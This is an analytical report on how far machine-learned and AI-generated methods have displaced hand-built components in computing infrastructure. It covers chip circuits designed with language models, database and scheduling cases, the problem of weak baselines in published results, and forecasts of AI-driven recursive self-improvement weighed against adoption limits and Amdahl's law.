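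This was a modest result, because the synthesis tools found the same saving on their own, so the finished chip would probably have been no bigger without AlphaEvolve. But it did show that a language model could edit production hardware code well enough for the people responsible for that code to accept the change.

In its 2026 update, Google DeepMind credits AlphaEvolve with a circuit design that went into TPU silicon. This is a bigger claim, and Google's hardware team had good reason to check the circuit carefully. But no figure for the area or power the circuit saved is public, so it cannot be compared with PrefixRL's adders. Both changes reach level 2 once the TPUs containing them are in service.

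### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip, built to run trained models rather than train new ones. OpenAI did the core design with some help from the chip company Broadcom, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) describes how its models improved the chip's circuits and some of AMD's. *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), covers the results in detail.

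The work on Jalapeño began in early 2025 with models that are now old, GPT-4o according to Phoenix and o3-mini according to Leiphone. The models tried different logic for the same operation, moved work between ticks, shared hardware between operations and cut the amount of intermediate data stored. They worked on the chip's matrix unit, which does the large multiplications, and its vector unit, which handles operations such as adding lists of numbers and converting between number formats.

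| Part of Jalapeño | Change in standard-cell area | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier | About −15% | Two ticks, now one |
| One adder | About −15% | Still two ticks |
| Whole vector unit | About −13% | Not reported |
| Whole matrix unit | About −10% | Not reported |

The multiplier produces its answer one clock cycle earlier than its predecessor, so the two are not strictly equivalent. Either engineers or the model had to make sure the surrounding circuits would read the answer at the right time.

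The figures for the whole units are OpenAI's estimates of what the models' changes saved. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said on the company's podcast that the team took components people had already optimised and used a lot of computation to improve them further, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. That suggests a reasonable baseline, but OpenAI has not published the circuits from before and after, so outsiders cannot judge how good the originals were. A first-generation chip is also likely to have more room for improvement than a design refined for a decade.

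The percentages apply to the logic cells of two units. If the vector unit's cells took up a tenth of the chip, shrinking them by 13% would free 1.3% of the chip. OpenAI says in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that the better arithmetic circuits let the team fit in more computing power without missing its schedule.

### Tests on the finished chip

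Phoenix reports that tests on OpenAI's physical Jalapeño chips confirmed the improvements. Such tests can show that the new multiplier gives correct answers at full clock speed, which is an engineer's main concern. They can't measure the 13% saving directly, because that would require building a second Jalapeño with the old circuits. The figure comes from comparing the two designs on a computer.

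OpenAI reports that in tests of the whole chip on three open models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as NVIDIA's Blackwell systems. The comparison uses each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 watts for NVIDIA's chips. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) say they watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's lab, but that OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They say the fair comparison is with NVIDIA's newer Rubin, which uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and had begun to ship.

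None of this shows how much the AI-written circuits contributed. OpenAI designed Jalapeño from scratch around language models, with its own memory layout and network, and attributes the gains to designing all of these together. Cutting about a tenth of the logic in two units probably explains only a small part of a 1.5-fold to 1.9-fold gain. The comparison is cleaner for the software that runs on the chip. For selected parts of one model, AI-generated code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code that human experts had written for the same hardware.

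In August 2026, Jalapeño existed only as engineering samples, and OpenAI planned to start using it in its data centres by the end of the year. The chip's rewritten circuits are at level 0 until it serves real users, and at level 2 after that.

### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the Jalapeño chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest cycle ever for an advanced chip of this kind. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the team's first hiring to tape-out, and say design work started in mid-2024.

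The sixteen-month and nine-month figures can both be right if they count from different starting dates. Sixteen months from mid-2024 puts tape-out in autumn 2025. Nine months before that is early 2025, which is also when the project began using OpenAI's models. On this reading, the team spent about the first seven months recruiting people and settling the architecture, and OpenAI's count starts when detailed design began. The dates are approximate, and OpenAI has not published the starting date for its count.

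How fast the schedule looks depends on which stages are counted. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* gives 18 to 24 months as the typical time for an advanced chip, including architecture design. The 16-month figure is the closer match to that span, and it is only a little shorter. The work left after tape-out includes testing the silicon, raising the share of chips that work and maturing the software, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. If tape-out came in autumn 2025 and deployment starts at the end of 2026, that work takes another year or more.

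It is also unclear how much of the speed came from AI. OpenAI gives some of the credit to close work between its engineers and Broadcom's, and Broadcom had long experience with custom chips. Shan and colleagues take the timeline as a sign that AI speeds up chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team, any of which could save months.

### AMD's flagship GPU

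The AMD results are the harder test because AMD's engineers had already spent years refining the blocks of its flagship GPU, a mature commercial product. Leiphone notes that at this stage even a 1% or 2% gain in power, performance and area (PPA) takes a lot of work. OpenAI's models rewrote the SystemVerilog of several important blocks, and Synopsys tools then checked that each change preserved the block's behaviour and estimated its PPA. The largest estimated improvement was 14%.

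AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and others in the production files for later versions. It also confirmed single-digit percentage improvements in important blocks of its next flagship processor. As with AlphaChip's layouts in Google's TPUs, this is strong evidence that the circuits are correct and useful.

The size of the gain is less certain. OpenAI has not said how the 14% divides between power, speed and area. That figure is also the top of a range for particular blocks, so the GPU as a whole will improve by less. Area savings can shrink during layout. Leiphone gives the example of a rewrite that merges two adders into one. The synthesized circuit has fewer cells, but data from distant parts of the block now has to reach the shared adder, and the longer wires need extra cells to drive them.

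OpenAI also says that the two companies made about a year's normal progress in under five months. That is an estimate, like ArchAgent's claim to have saved months of work, because no second team worked on the same blocks without the models.

People still did much of the work. AMD's engineers had written the blocks that the models started from, and AMD decided which changes to accept. OpenAI states in its job advertisement *Software Engineer, AI for Chip Design* that it aims to build tools that help engineers on real designs. It has not disclosed how many candidates the models produced for each one that was kept, or which equivalence checks they had to pass. No one has published measurements of a finished AMD chip with the new circuits, so they are at level 0 for now. They will reach level 2 if the chip ships with them.

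### A processor from a written specification

OpenAI also tested its models on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both use RISC-V, a free set of processor instructions that anyone may build hardware for. In one task, the models received a processor's existing RTL and had to make the processor faster. In the other, they had to design the processor from only a written specification and a template for its external connections.

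Leiphone explains the scoring. A design got zero if it failed the functional tests or took up more than 16 times the original's area. Otherwise, its score depended on two numbers whose product is the speed of the processor:

instructions per second = instructions per tick × ticks per second

A processor that finishes one instruction every four clock ticks at 400 MHz runs 100 million instructions a second, half as many as one that finishes an instruction every tick at 200 MHz. The figures for instructions per tick came from programs that the models had not seen, and Yosys, a free synthesis program, estimated the clock speeds.

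The evaluation covered 9,881 scored runs. When improving existing code, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average score on both processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, with about 112,000 tokens (pieces of text) per run. Its average on PicoRV32 was about twice that of GPT-6 Astra. All five models scored higher when designing from the specification, where GPT-6.2 Astra averaged more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex, on a normalised scale.

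The comparison is uneven, so it is weak evidence that AI designs better processors when it doesn't build on human work. A model working from the specification could leave out features of the original, such as performance counters and some extra instructions, as OpenAI acknowledges. The area limit was also very loose. PicoRV32's designer gave up speed to keep the processor small, so a model allowed 16 times the area could easily beat its speed. An industrial customer would want both speed and small area. Starting fresh may still help, since a model that edits old code has to respect decisions made throughout it.

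OpenAI plans stricter requirements, smaller area limits and timing checks after physical design. It is also working with Synopsys to train a model called GPT-Synopsys to operate design software as a professional engineer would. A model that can read a timing report may waste fewer expensive runs on hopeless candidates.

### Claims of whole designs

Others claim that AI has designed a whole chip or processor. Architect Labs has demonstrated its Redwood design on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after they buy it. This is a serious test of whether a design works, since an FPGA can run real software for billions of clock cycles, far more than a simulator manages in the same time. The case for another processor, Frostbite, rests on tests done before manufacture.

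An FPGA is a poor test of a chip design's quality because it builds the circuit from general-purpose blocks that are larger and slower than standard cells. Its speed and power use are therefore a poor guide to those of a custom chip. Estimates from synthesis are closer, and estimates made after routing are closer still, because every wire's length is known by then. Even those depend on the factory's model of its manufacturing process and on assumptions about which parts of the chip will be busy.

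Pre-silicon figures can support a claim that a design is correct, and they can rank two versions of one circuit if the same tools processed both. OpenAI and AMD used them this way. They are much weaker support for a claim that a new processor beats a rival already on sale, because that compares forecasts of the new processor's speed and power with measurements of the rival's.

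## How the nine cases compare

The table below lists each case at the highest displacement level that public evidence supported in December 2026. An outside test is one run by people who had not built the learned method. The figures for gains come from the organisations that built or use the methods.

| Case | First well-known claim | Strongest outside test | Gain reported for the version used | Level | Type |
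|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database indexes | Lookups up to 70% faster than a B-tree's (2017) | Modern B-trees were faster on all 12 datasets | None | 0 | Online model |
| Query optimizers | About as good as Oracle's and Microsoft's (2019) | PostgreSQL did best in almost all experiments | 10% to 30% less processor time on three of five test projects (LOAM) | 2 | Online model |
| Video streaming and congestion control | Video score 12% to 25% above the best rival (2017) | No clear cut in stalls, and a worse picture than a simple rule gave | 1.6% higher bitrate in a one-week test | 0 | Online model |
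| Data-centre cooling | 40% less cooling energy (2016) | None | 20% less fan energy (Meta's pilot) | 2 | Online model |
| Chip floorplans | Layouts comparable to human ones in under six hours (2021) | Simulated annealing used less wire in seven of nine cases | Less wire than human layouts | 2 | Offline search |
| Sorting and matrix multiplication | Sorting five numbers up to 70% faster (2023) | Plain C++ sorted three numbers 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast | About 1.7% on long lists | 2 for sorting, 0 for matrices | Offline search |
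| AlphaEvolve at Google | 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources recovered (2025) | None of the deployed code | The same 0.7%, and 1% of Gemini's training time | 2 | Offline search |
| Compiler heuristics | Programs about 5% to 6% smaller (2021) | None | Programs 3% to 7% smaller | 2 | Online model, but only while compiling |
| Circuits | Adders up to 30% smaller (2022) | None | One adder 25% smaller | 2 for NVIDIA's adders, 0 for OpenAI's and AMD's circuits | Offline search |

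Outsiders have run a serious test in five of the nine cases, and the learned method performed worse in all five. The result can depend on the choice of test, however. Wongkham and colleagues, also outsiders, found that learned indexes performed better on most single-threaded workloads. The other four cases are all at level 2, and no outsider has checked their results.

Outside testers may find smaller gains because they use stronger baselines, or because they lack what made the method work, such as Google's private TPU blocks. Stronger baselines are the better explanation for indexes and sorting, where the code and data are public. For AlphaChip, nobody outside Google can rule out that testers lacked something the method needed.

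### Counting the replacements

Seven of the nine cases reach level 2, and the other two are at level 0. None reaches level 3, partly because operators do not want that. *GenAI for Systems* (2026) reports that production memory systems combine learned components with rule-based checks and a predictable fallback, because regressions are expensive.

The seven-out-of-nine count depends heavily on the unit:

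| What one counts | At level 2 or above | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The nine cases | 7 | 78% |
| Separate jobs, with streaming split from congestion control and sorting from matrix multiplication | 7 of 11 | 64% |
| The nine cases, without methods that Google developed | 3 | 33% |
| Published learned query optimizers | 1 of at least 43 | About 2% |
| Whole systems replaced | 0 of 9 | 0% |

Excluding Google's methods leaves three cases: Alibaba's query optimizer, Meta's cooling controller and NVIDIA's adders. The fourth row is based on the 14 learned optimizers named in Marcus's slides and at least 29 others mentioned there. LOAM is the only learned optimizer publicly known to choose plans in production, though Microsoft's QO-Advisor is in use at level 1.

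One entry, learned indexes, is in dispute. Tan lists them among the methods that have reached real deployments, which contradicts Vashisth and Kemme, but does not name a product. If Tan is right, the count in the first row becomes eight of nine.

The share is above 99% when each code edit is counted separately. *Has Machine Learning for Systems Reached an Inflection Point?* (Maas, 2025) describes ECO, a Google system in which language models find and rewrite slow code across the company. In one year, Google accepted about 6,400 of ECO's changes and had to undo fewer than 0.5% of them. The accepted changes saved the equivalent of 2 million processor cores. The share leaves out edits that tests or human reviewers rejected.

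### Four explanations

Four properties might explain why some learned methods reached production and others did not:

- Engineers can check how well the output performs before anyone relies on it.
- The score that guides training or search is cheap and close to the real goal.
- One bad decision costs little.
- The owner of the system built the method.

The next table uses each property as a rule that predicts level 2 if the answer is yes and level 0 if it is no.

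| Job | Level | Checked before use | Cheap, faithful score | Bad decision costs little | Owner built it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 0 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of query plan | 2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Video bitrate | 0 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Congestion control | 0 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cooling | 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip floorplan | 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
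| Sorting | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Matrix multiplication | 0 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Job scheduling (Borg) | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inlining | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arithmetic circuits | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correct predictions | | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a rule that always predicted level 2 would be right seven times. Several of the answers also depend on judgement. Requiring at least two of the three better properties predicts nine of the eleven jobs correctly, but with so few jobs it is easy to find a combination that fits.

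The rule that learned methods are adopted when their output can be checked before use fails for cooling and LOAM, which make live decisions that nobody can test in advance. It also fails for matrix multiplication, where algebra proves a scheme correct but the scheme saves too little time to be worth using. Organisations that considered both checkable and uncheckable methods for the same job give better evidence of the value of checking than the table does, because the job stayed the same in each comparison. Google preferred AlphaEvolve's short function to a deep RL policy for Borg. Facebook turned its bitrate network into a formula with three constants. Database companies turned down live RL but adopted offline searches for better plans.

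Learned methods have usually been adopted where their results can be scored quickly and accurately, but there are exceptions. Chip floorplanning is the clearest. AlphaChip's proxy cost predicts timing poorly, yet Google uses its layouts. Engineers can make up for a poor score by evaluating the finished layouts properly and keeping only the good ones. LOAM also reached production despite noisy measurements. Learned indexes, by contrast, have not widely replaced conventional ones, even though anyone can time a lookup in a few seconds.

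The rule that learned methods win where bad decisions do little harm predicts the nine cases worse than guessing. A faulty circuit or layout could ruin a chip, but learned methods design both, because engineers catch most errors before manufacture. A slow index lookup or a few blurry seconds of video does little harm, but hand-built methods still do those jobs. Tan's partial explanation is that the lowest-stakes decisions in a computer system tend to be the most frequent, which leaves little time to run a model for each. This explains indexes and congestion control but not video, where the player has seconds to choose each chunk.

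**Ownership.** In six of the seven jobs at level 2, the system's owner built the learned method. The exception is sorting, where DeepMind's routines went into a library that the LLVM project maintains. AMD has also accepted circuits from OpenAI's models for chips that have not yet reached production. Owners do not always adopt the methods they build. *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* reports that a learned index tested by Google's own team in Bigtable cut average lookup time by 36% and raised throughput by 55%. Those preliminary tests used five servers and random integer keys, which are easy for a linear model to fit. There is no public sign that the index became the default.

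Owners have the workload records, the right to change the system and, most importantly, the scale. If a learned method cuts computing costs by 1%, a company that spends $1 billion a year on computing saves $10 million, while one that spends $1 million saves $10,000, which would not pay for an engineer to maintain the method.

The strength of the existing method may matter as much as any of the four properties. Maas notes that in image recognition no conventional method came close to neural networks, and asks what the equivalent advantage would be in computer systems. Experts have spent decades improving sorting, B-trees and congestion control, so learned methods often have little room to do better.

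### Weak baselines and selective reporting

The best measurement of how weak baselines inflate results comes from fluid simulation, where researchers train neural networks to solve equations faster than standard numerical methods. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 articles that compared the two on speed or amount of computation. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning did better and four that it did worse. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76, or 79%, had used a weak baseline.

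To be fair, a comparison had to match the methods on accuracy or running time and use a standard method that was efficient for the problem. The first requirement matters because standard solvers can also trade accuracy for speed. Suppose a standard solver takes 100 seconds to produce a very accurate answer, and a neural network takes 1 second to produce a rough one. If the standard solver can produce an equally rough answer in half a second, the network is half as fast at that accuracy, not 100 times as fast.

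McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. One network that its developers had reported as 12 times faster was 35 to 500 times slower in the rerun. Another still did better than the standard method, but its advantage fell from about 1,000 times to 7. Articles with fair baselines also tended to report smaller gains.

In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 reported only positive results and none reported only negative ones. A further comparison tested whether researchers mention speed when it is unflattering. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, 80% made that claim in the abstract, but of 60 articles on a type of network that specialists know to be slower, only 8% gave the comparison in the abstract.

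The 79% figure does not apply directly to computing infrastructure. The review covered one family of equations, and the two specialists who wrote it judged the baselines themselves, giving articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. But the same faults appear in several of the nine cases. Early comparisons of learned indexes used general-purpose B-trees, tests of two learned query optimizers switched off some of PostgreSQL's methods, and AlphaDev's largest speedup was over a library that had not adopted known branch-free code.

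An audit much closer to infrastructure reached a similar conclusion. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, re-examined three influential RL systems that decide how to share computers among programs. One of them is an autoscaler, which adds copies of a service when demand rises and removes them when it falls. The researchers fed it measurements that were 10 seconds old, as often happens in production, and compared it with two hand-built controllers:

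| Hand-built controller | Advantage of the learned autoscaler, in cost units |
|---|---|
| Simple threshold rule supplied with the simulator | 965 |
| Equivalent of the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services | 23 |

The simple rule did badly because it swung between too few copies and too many. The Kubernetes-style controller ignores small changes and waits five minutes before removing copies, so old measurements did not make it swing in the same way. With up-to-date measurements, it was cheaper than the learned autoscaler.

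The learned autoscaler also changed the service's configuration about 1,500 times in each test period, compared with 56 for the threshold rule. The cost formula gave these changes a weight of only 1%, but an operator might care about them much more.

Decima, the second system, has a different fault in that nobody can check its published result with its public code. Its developers reported a 21% improvement over tuned hand-written rules on a cluster of 25 machines, but the public code contains only a simulator and simpler rival schedulers. Using that code, Khilji and colleagues measured a 3.0% advantage, and Decima also beat a stronger scheduler that they added. Their result does not refute the 21%, because the conditions were different.

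Khilji and colleagues blame incentives, saying that reviewers reward benchmark gains and researchers pick baselines that are easy to run. Their audit covers only three systems, two of them from overlapping teams, and relies on simulators. Still, the autoscaler result is persuasive because only the rival controller changed in that test.

Benchmarks can also be too easy for both learned and hand-engineered methods. *NeurBench* (2025) notes that changes in data and workload can make learned database components ineffective, and that earlier benchmarks tested only particular kinds of change. *Updatable Learned Indexes Meet Disk-Resident DBMS* (2023) describes itself as the first study to test on disk whether learned indexes that accept new records could replace the B-tree. It appeared about six years after the original claim and found that the indexes needed major changes and took up more storage.

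Claims can become exaggerated as researchers repeat them. *BLI* (2025) cites the benchmark by Wongkham and colleagues as showing that learned indexes can outperform traditional ones by over 80% in throughput. In the benchmark, 80% was the share of single-threaded tests that the best learned index won.

Some gains shrink when measured over the whole workload, even against a fair baseline, because the component is a small part of it, as with AlphaEvolve's kernel for Gemini and QO-Advisor's hints.

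### The cost of keeping a learned component

A published speedup usually leaves out the work of running the method for years. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), the trained model is commonly a small part of a production system, and much of the risk lies in the system's data sources, configuration, connecting code and feedback loops. In a feedback loop, a model's decisions shape the data it later learns from. For example, a cooling controller that rarely tries unusual settings collects little data about them. The MLSystems Book Newsletter puts the model at roughly 5% of the code, citing a 2015 paper by Google engineers, but this figure is best read as a rule of thumb.

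Google's scheduler for virtual machines (VMs), which are rented slices of a physical computer, is an example of the work involved. According to Maas, it predicts each VM's lifetime to decide where to put it. The predictions have to be quick, because the scheduler may score 10 to 100 VMs for each request. The team therefore used decision trees that run inside the scheduler, with a median delay of 9 microseconds per prediction. At that speed, 100 predictions in sequence take about 1 millisecond of the 10 milliseconds that a scheduler handling 100 requests a second has for each request.

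The team also had to test each new model on past data, roll it out gradually and watch for regressions. It ships the model with the scheduler's code, so engineers can reuse their existing release tests, but the model may be out of date when it arrives. Maas says Google had to build a lot of custom infrastructure and change its systems to make this work. That work is easier to justify across Google's cloud than for a single company's database.

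### Why "how often" has no single percentage

Failed pilots usually go unpublished, which makes learned methods look more successful than they are. Google declined to publish the internal paper that questioned AlphaChip, and its list of AlphaEvolve customers includes no failures. Companies may also keep successes secret to avoid helping their competitors. AlphaEvolve's scheduling function ran in Google's data centres for more than a year before the company announced it.

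An invented example shows how far these effects could distort the record. Suppose companies run 100 pilots and 20 lead to lasting use, a true success rate of 20%. If they publish 10 of the successes and 5 of the failures, readers see a success rate of 67%. If they publish the same 5 failures but keep all but 2 successes secret, readers see 29%. Outsiders do not know what share of successes or failures is published, so they cannot correct for the distortion.

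The PACMI workshop, *Practical Adoption Challenges of ML for Systems*, asks for papers about the obstacles to using learned methods in real systems, which should lead to more reports of failure. Researchers still have more to gain from reporting a success.

The nine cases are also not a random sample, because they were chosen for their substantial public record. Tan lists five other deployments: memory allocation, admission to flash caches, eviction in a content-delivery network, memory placement for VMs and VM scheduling. Adding them would raise the share at level 2 to 12 of 14, or 86%. Khilji and colleagues list five types of service orchestration, and RL has not displaced hand-built control, or machine-learning-assisted versions of it, in any of them. Adding those to the original nine instead would lower the share to 7 of 14, or 50%. Both additions are biased, because Tan was listing successes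 and Khilji and colleagues were explaining why RL was absent.

In 50% to 86% of well-studied areas, at least one organisation has put a learned method in charge of some decision. The share falls to about a third if Google's methods are left out. The best available estimate of the share of published methods running in production is about 2%, which comes from query optimizers and could be too low because of secrecy. None of the nine cases shows a learned method replacing a whole system. The best measure of replacement would be the share of all decisions in working infrastructure that learned methods now make, but nobody has published that figure.

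## Forecasts that AI will redesign its own computing infrastructure

In all nine cases, people chose the component to improve, built the test and decided whether to use the result. Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over this work too, and to keep improving the software and chips they run on. An AI system helping build a better successor, which in turn helps build an even better one, is an example of recursive self-improvement. If each round comes much faster than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion.

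Senior figures at the major Western AI companies take the idea seriously. In a signed statement published by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, they write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They add that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, and they want the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace.

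### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, describe three loops through which AI could speed up its own development:

1. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and code, so existing chips do more. A change can take effect as soon as it passes its tests.
2. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. Factories have to make them before anyone benefits.
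3. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips. This is the slowest loop because it requires construction.

They measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. If a new algorithm trains an equally good model with half the computation, effective compute doubles. They estimate that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits. If the software loop runs out of improvements early, the other two loops could still cause an explosion, though it would start more gradually.

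Most of the nine cases belong to the software loop. AlphaChip, PrefixRL and the circuits rewritten by language models belong to the chip technology loop, and none of the cases involves building chip factories.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, which summarises this research, assumes that AI will be able to do a human worker's job and explores what would follow. It does not try to judge whether or when that will happen. The record of learned infrastructure is evidence about that assumption, so it can't show that the reasoning that follows from it is wrong.

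### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put dates on the software loop in *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2026, AI multiplies the company's rate of algorithmic progress by 1.5, so it makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. In 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI that codes better than any human, but the multiplier rises only to 4, because coding is not the only thing that limits research. Later that year a much larger and better AI workforce raises it to about 50, and a shortage of computing power for experiments stops it from going higher.

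The forecast therefore includes bottlenecks, and sceptics disagree with it about how large they are. The scenario also depends little on AI-designed hardware. In an accompanying forecast, the world's AI computing power grows about 2.25-fold a year, mostly because companies buy more and better chips. The acceleration in the scenario comes from better methods of training AI. The closest case on record is learned optimizers such as VeLO, which no developer of a large language model is known to use.

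### Ricursive Intelligence

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip work, founded Ricursive Intelligence on the idea that AI and chips can improve each other. The company raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion, according to *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The article also says that Jeff Dean, who defended AlphaChip alongside them, has founded a company called Discovery Loop that will also work on chip design.

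Ricursive Intelligence's main public result so far is a language model. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports that the company spent $32 million on it, including all research and failed experiments. The model scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of computer work done through typed commands, slightly ahead of American open models several times its size. An internal version powers the company's chip-design platform.

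Ricursive says it built the model to "begin closing the loop" between models and hardware. So far the influence runs only from hardware to model, because the company chose the model's structure to suit NVIDIA's existing chips. In the announcement, Ricursive mentions no finished chip and does not say how much the model improves a chip design.

The gains from better training methods were much larger than any in the record of learned infrastructure. Ricursive tested a series of changes to an open recipe for training language models, most of them published by other groups. Combined, the changes gave similar performance on code with up to 16 times less computation in models of 4 billion parameters. Part of that gain came from adding much more code to the training data, which would not help equally with other subjects. Researchers ran this process, and Ricursive does not credit AI with finding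 the changes. Gains of this size show why forecasters concentrate on training algorithms rather than sorting routines.

### Slow adoption and missing complements

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt them, and argue that each stage has its own limits on its speed. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until their owners reorganised the floor around many small motors instead of one central engine.

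Chip companies show some of this caution. Huxiu describes a typical pilot of an AI design tool, in which fewer than ten engineers share four or five licences for 12 to 18 months before the company decides whether to expand. The caution is reasonable, because an error can cost tens of millions of dollars and cause months of delay. But adoption may be speeding up. ChipAgents, which sells AI agents for chip engineering, said its annualised revenue grew sixfold in the first half of 2026 and that more than 120 semiconductor companies had deployed its product.

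The argument about adoption is weaker for AI companies' own infrastructure. Google can change a scheduling rule in its data centres without persuading customers, and most learned methods that reached production were deployed by the company that built them. If adoption were the only obstacle, the feedback loop would run fastest inside AI companies, which is where forecasters expect it.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a different argument that does apply inside AI companies. In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they point out that the Industrial Revolution took far more than extra horsepower. Farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed around the same time, and each made the others more useful. By the same reasoning, a chip with a faster adder needs memory that can supply data fast enough, software that uses the adder, and enough electricity. In a November 2026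 debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

A 20% chance within about two years is high for a sceptic, and it shows how far the range of opinion has moved. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) is also sceptical of self-improvement, and its introduction describes belief in a fast take-off as widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs.

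### Amdahl's law

Much of this disagreement is about a formula from computer engineering. Amdahl's law gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job. If that part takes a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

For AlphaEvolve's Gemini kernel, s was 1.23 and training time fell by 1%, so the formula gives a p of about 5%. Even a kernel that took no time would have cut training time by only about 5%.

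The same formula applies to chip development. Experts quoted by Huxiu say that a complex logic chip takes about two years to design, including 12 to 14 months to write and check the hardware code. If AI did that work instantly and everything else stayed the same, the design would take 10 to 12 months, a speedup of 2 to 2.4. If manufacturing, testing and software then took another year, roughly as they have for OpenAI's Jalapeño, the whole project would shrink from 36 months to between 22 and 24, a speedup of 1.5 to 1.6.

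Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, but people usually change the job when one part becomes much faster. A team that can write code ten times as fast may prepare ten times as many experiments and run only the most promising, or design several chips at once. It may also use the time saved to speed up the slow part, for example by writing a better simulator. Forecasters who expect acceleration are in effect assuming that researchers or AI agents will reorganise the work around whatever remains slow. This is hardest for experiments that need thousands of chips for weeks.

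### How many small gains equal a year of new chips

Companies also increase effective compute simply by buying chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If that rate holds, the total installed capacity will eventually grow at about the same rate. Improvements to infrastructure multiply this capacity, so the number needed to match a year's growth is

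number of gains = ln(2.5) ÷ ln(1 + size of each gain)

| Size of each gain | A gain of similar size | Number needed to match 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | AlphaEvolve's scheduling function | About 131 |
| 1% | AlphaEvolve's kernel for Gemini | About 92 |
| 3% | The low end of the savings from Google's inlining network | About 31 |
| 10% | OpenAI's estimated saving in Jalapeño's matrix unit | About 10 |

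The last two rows overstate the gains, because those methods saved 3% of a program's size and 10% of one unit's area, rather than of all computing. The gains must also apply to all the work and not overlap. Two improvements to the same kernel cannot together save more time than the kernel took.

Purchases at this rate add 1% to capacity about every four days, so a 1% efficiency gain is worth having but hardly changes the trend. It would save about $2 billion on a budget the size of Alphabet's infrastructure spending for 2026, which The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) puts at nearly $205 billion.

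The comparison depends on the growth rate, and efficiency gains matter more when hardware grows more slowly. An earlier Epoch estimate, which 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cited in July, put the doubling time of global AI computing capacity at seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. Matching a year of that growth would take about 119 efficiency gains of 1%. If growth in chip sales slowed to 1.5-fold a year, about 41 would be enough. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and could be a lull between generations of chips.

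When each gain in computing efficiency is small, feeding it back into research speeds progress only slightly. A team that starts out finding one 1% improvement a month, and whose research becomes 1% faster with each, would find thirteen in 12.3 months instead of 13. If each improvement were worth 10%, the same thirteen would take less than eight months, and the team would end with 3.5 times its starting efficiency. This example assumes that each improvement is no harder to find than the last, which is unlikely for code that engineers have optimised for years. It also assumes that research speeds up in step with computing efficiency, although some research time goes to thinking and waiting.

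These sums are evidence against forecasts that rely on many small infrastructure improvements. They are weaker evidence against *AI 2027* or Forethought's software loop, which rely mainly on better training algorithms.

### What Google DeepMind has measured

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, although AI was automating parts of the work while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

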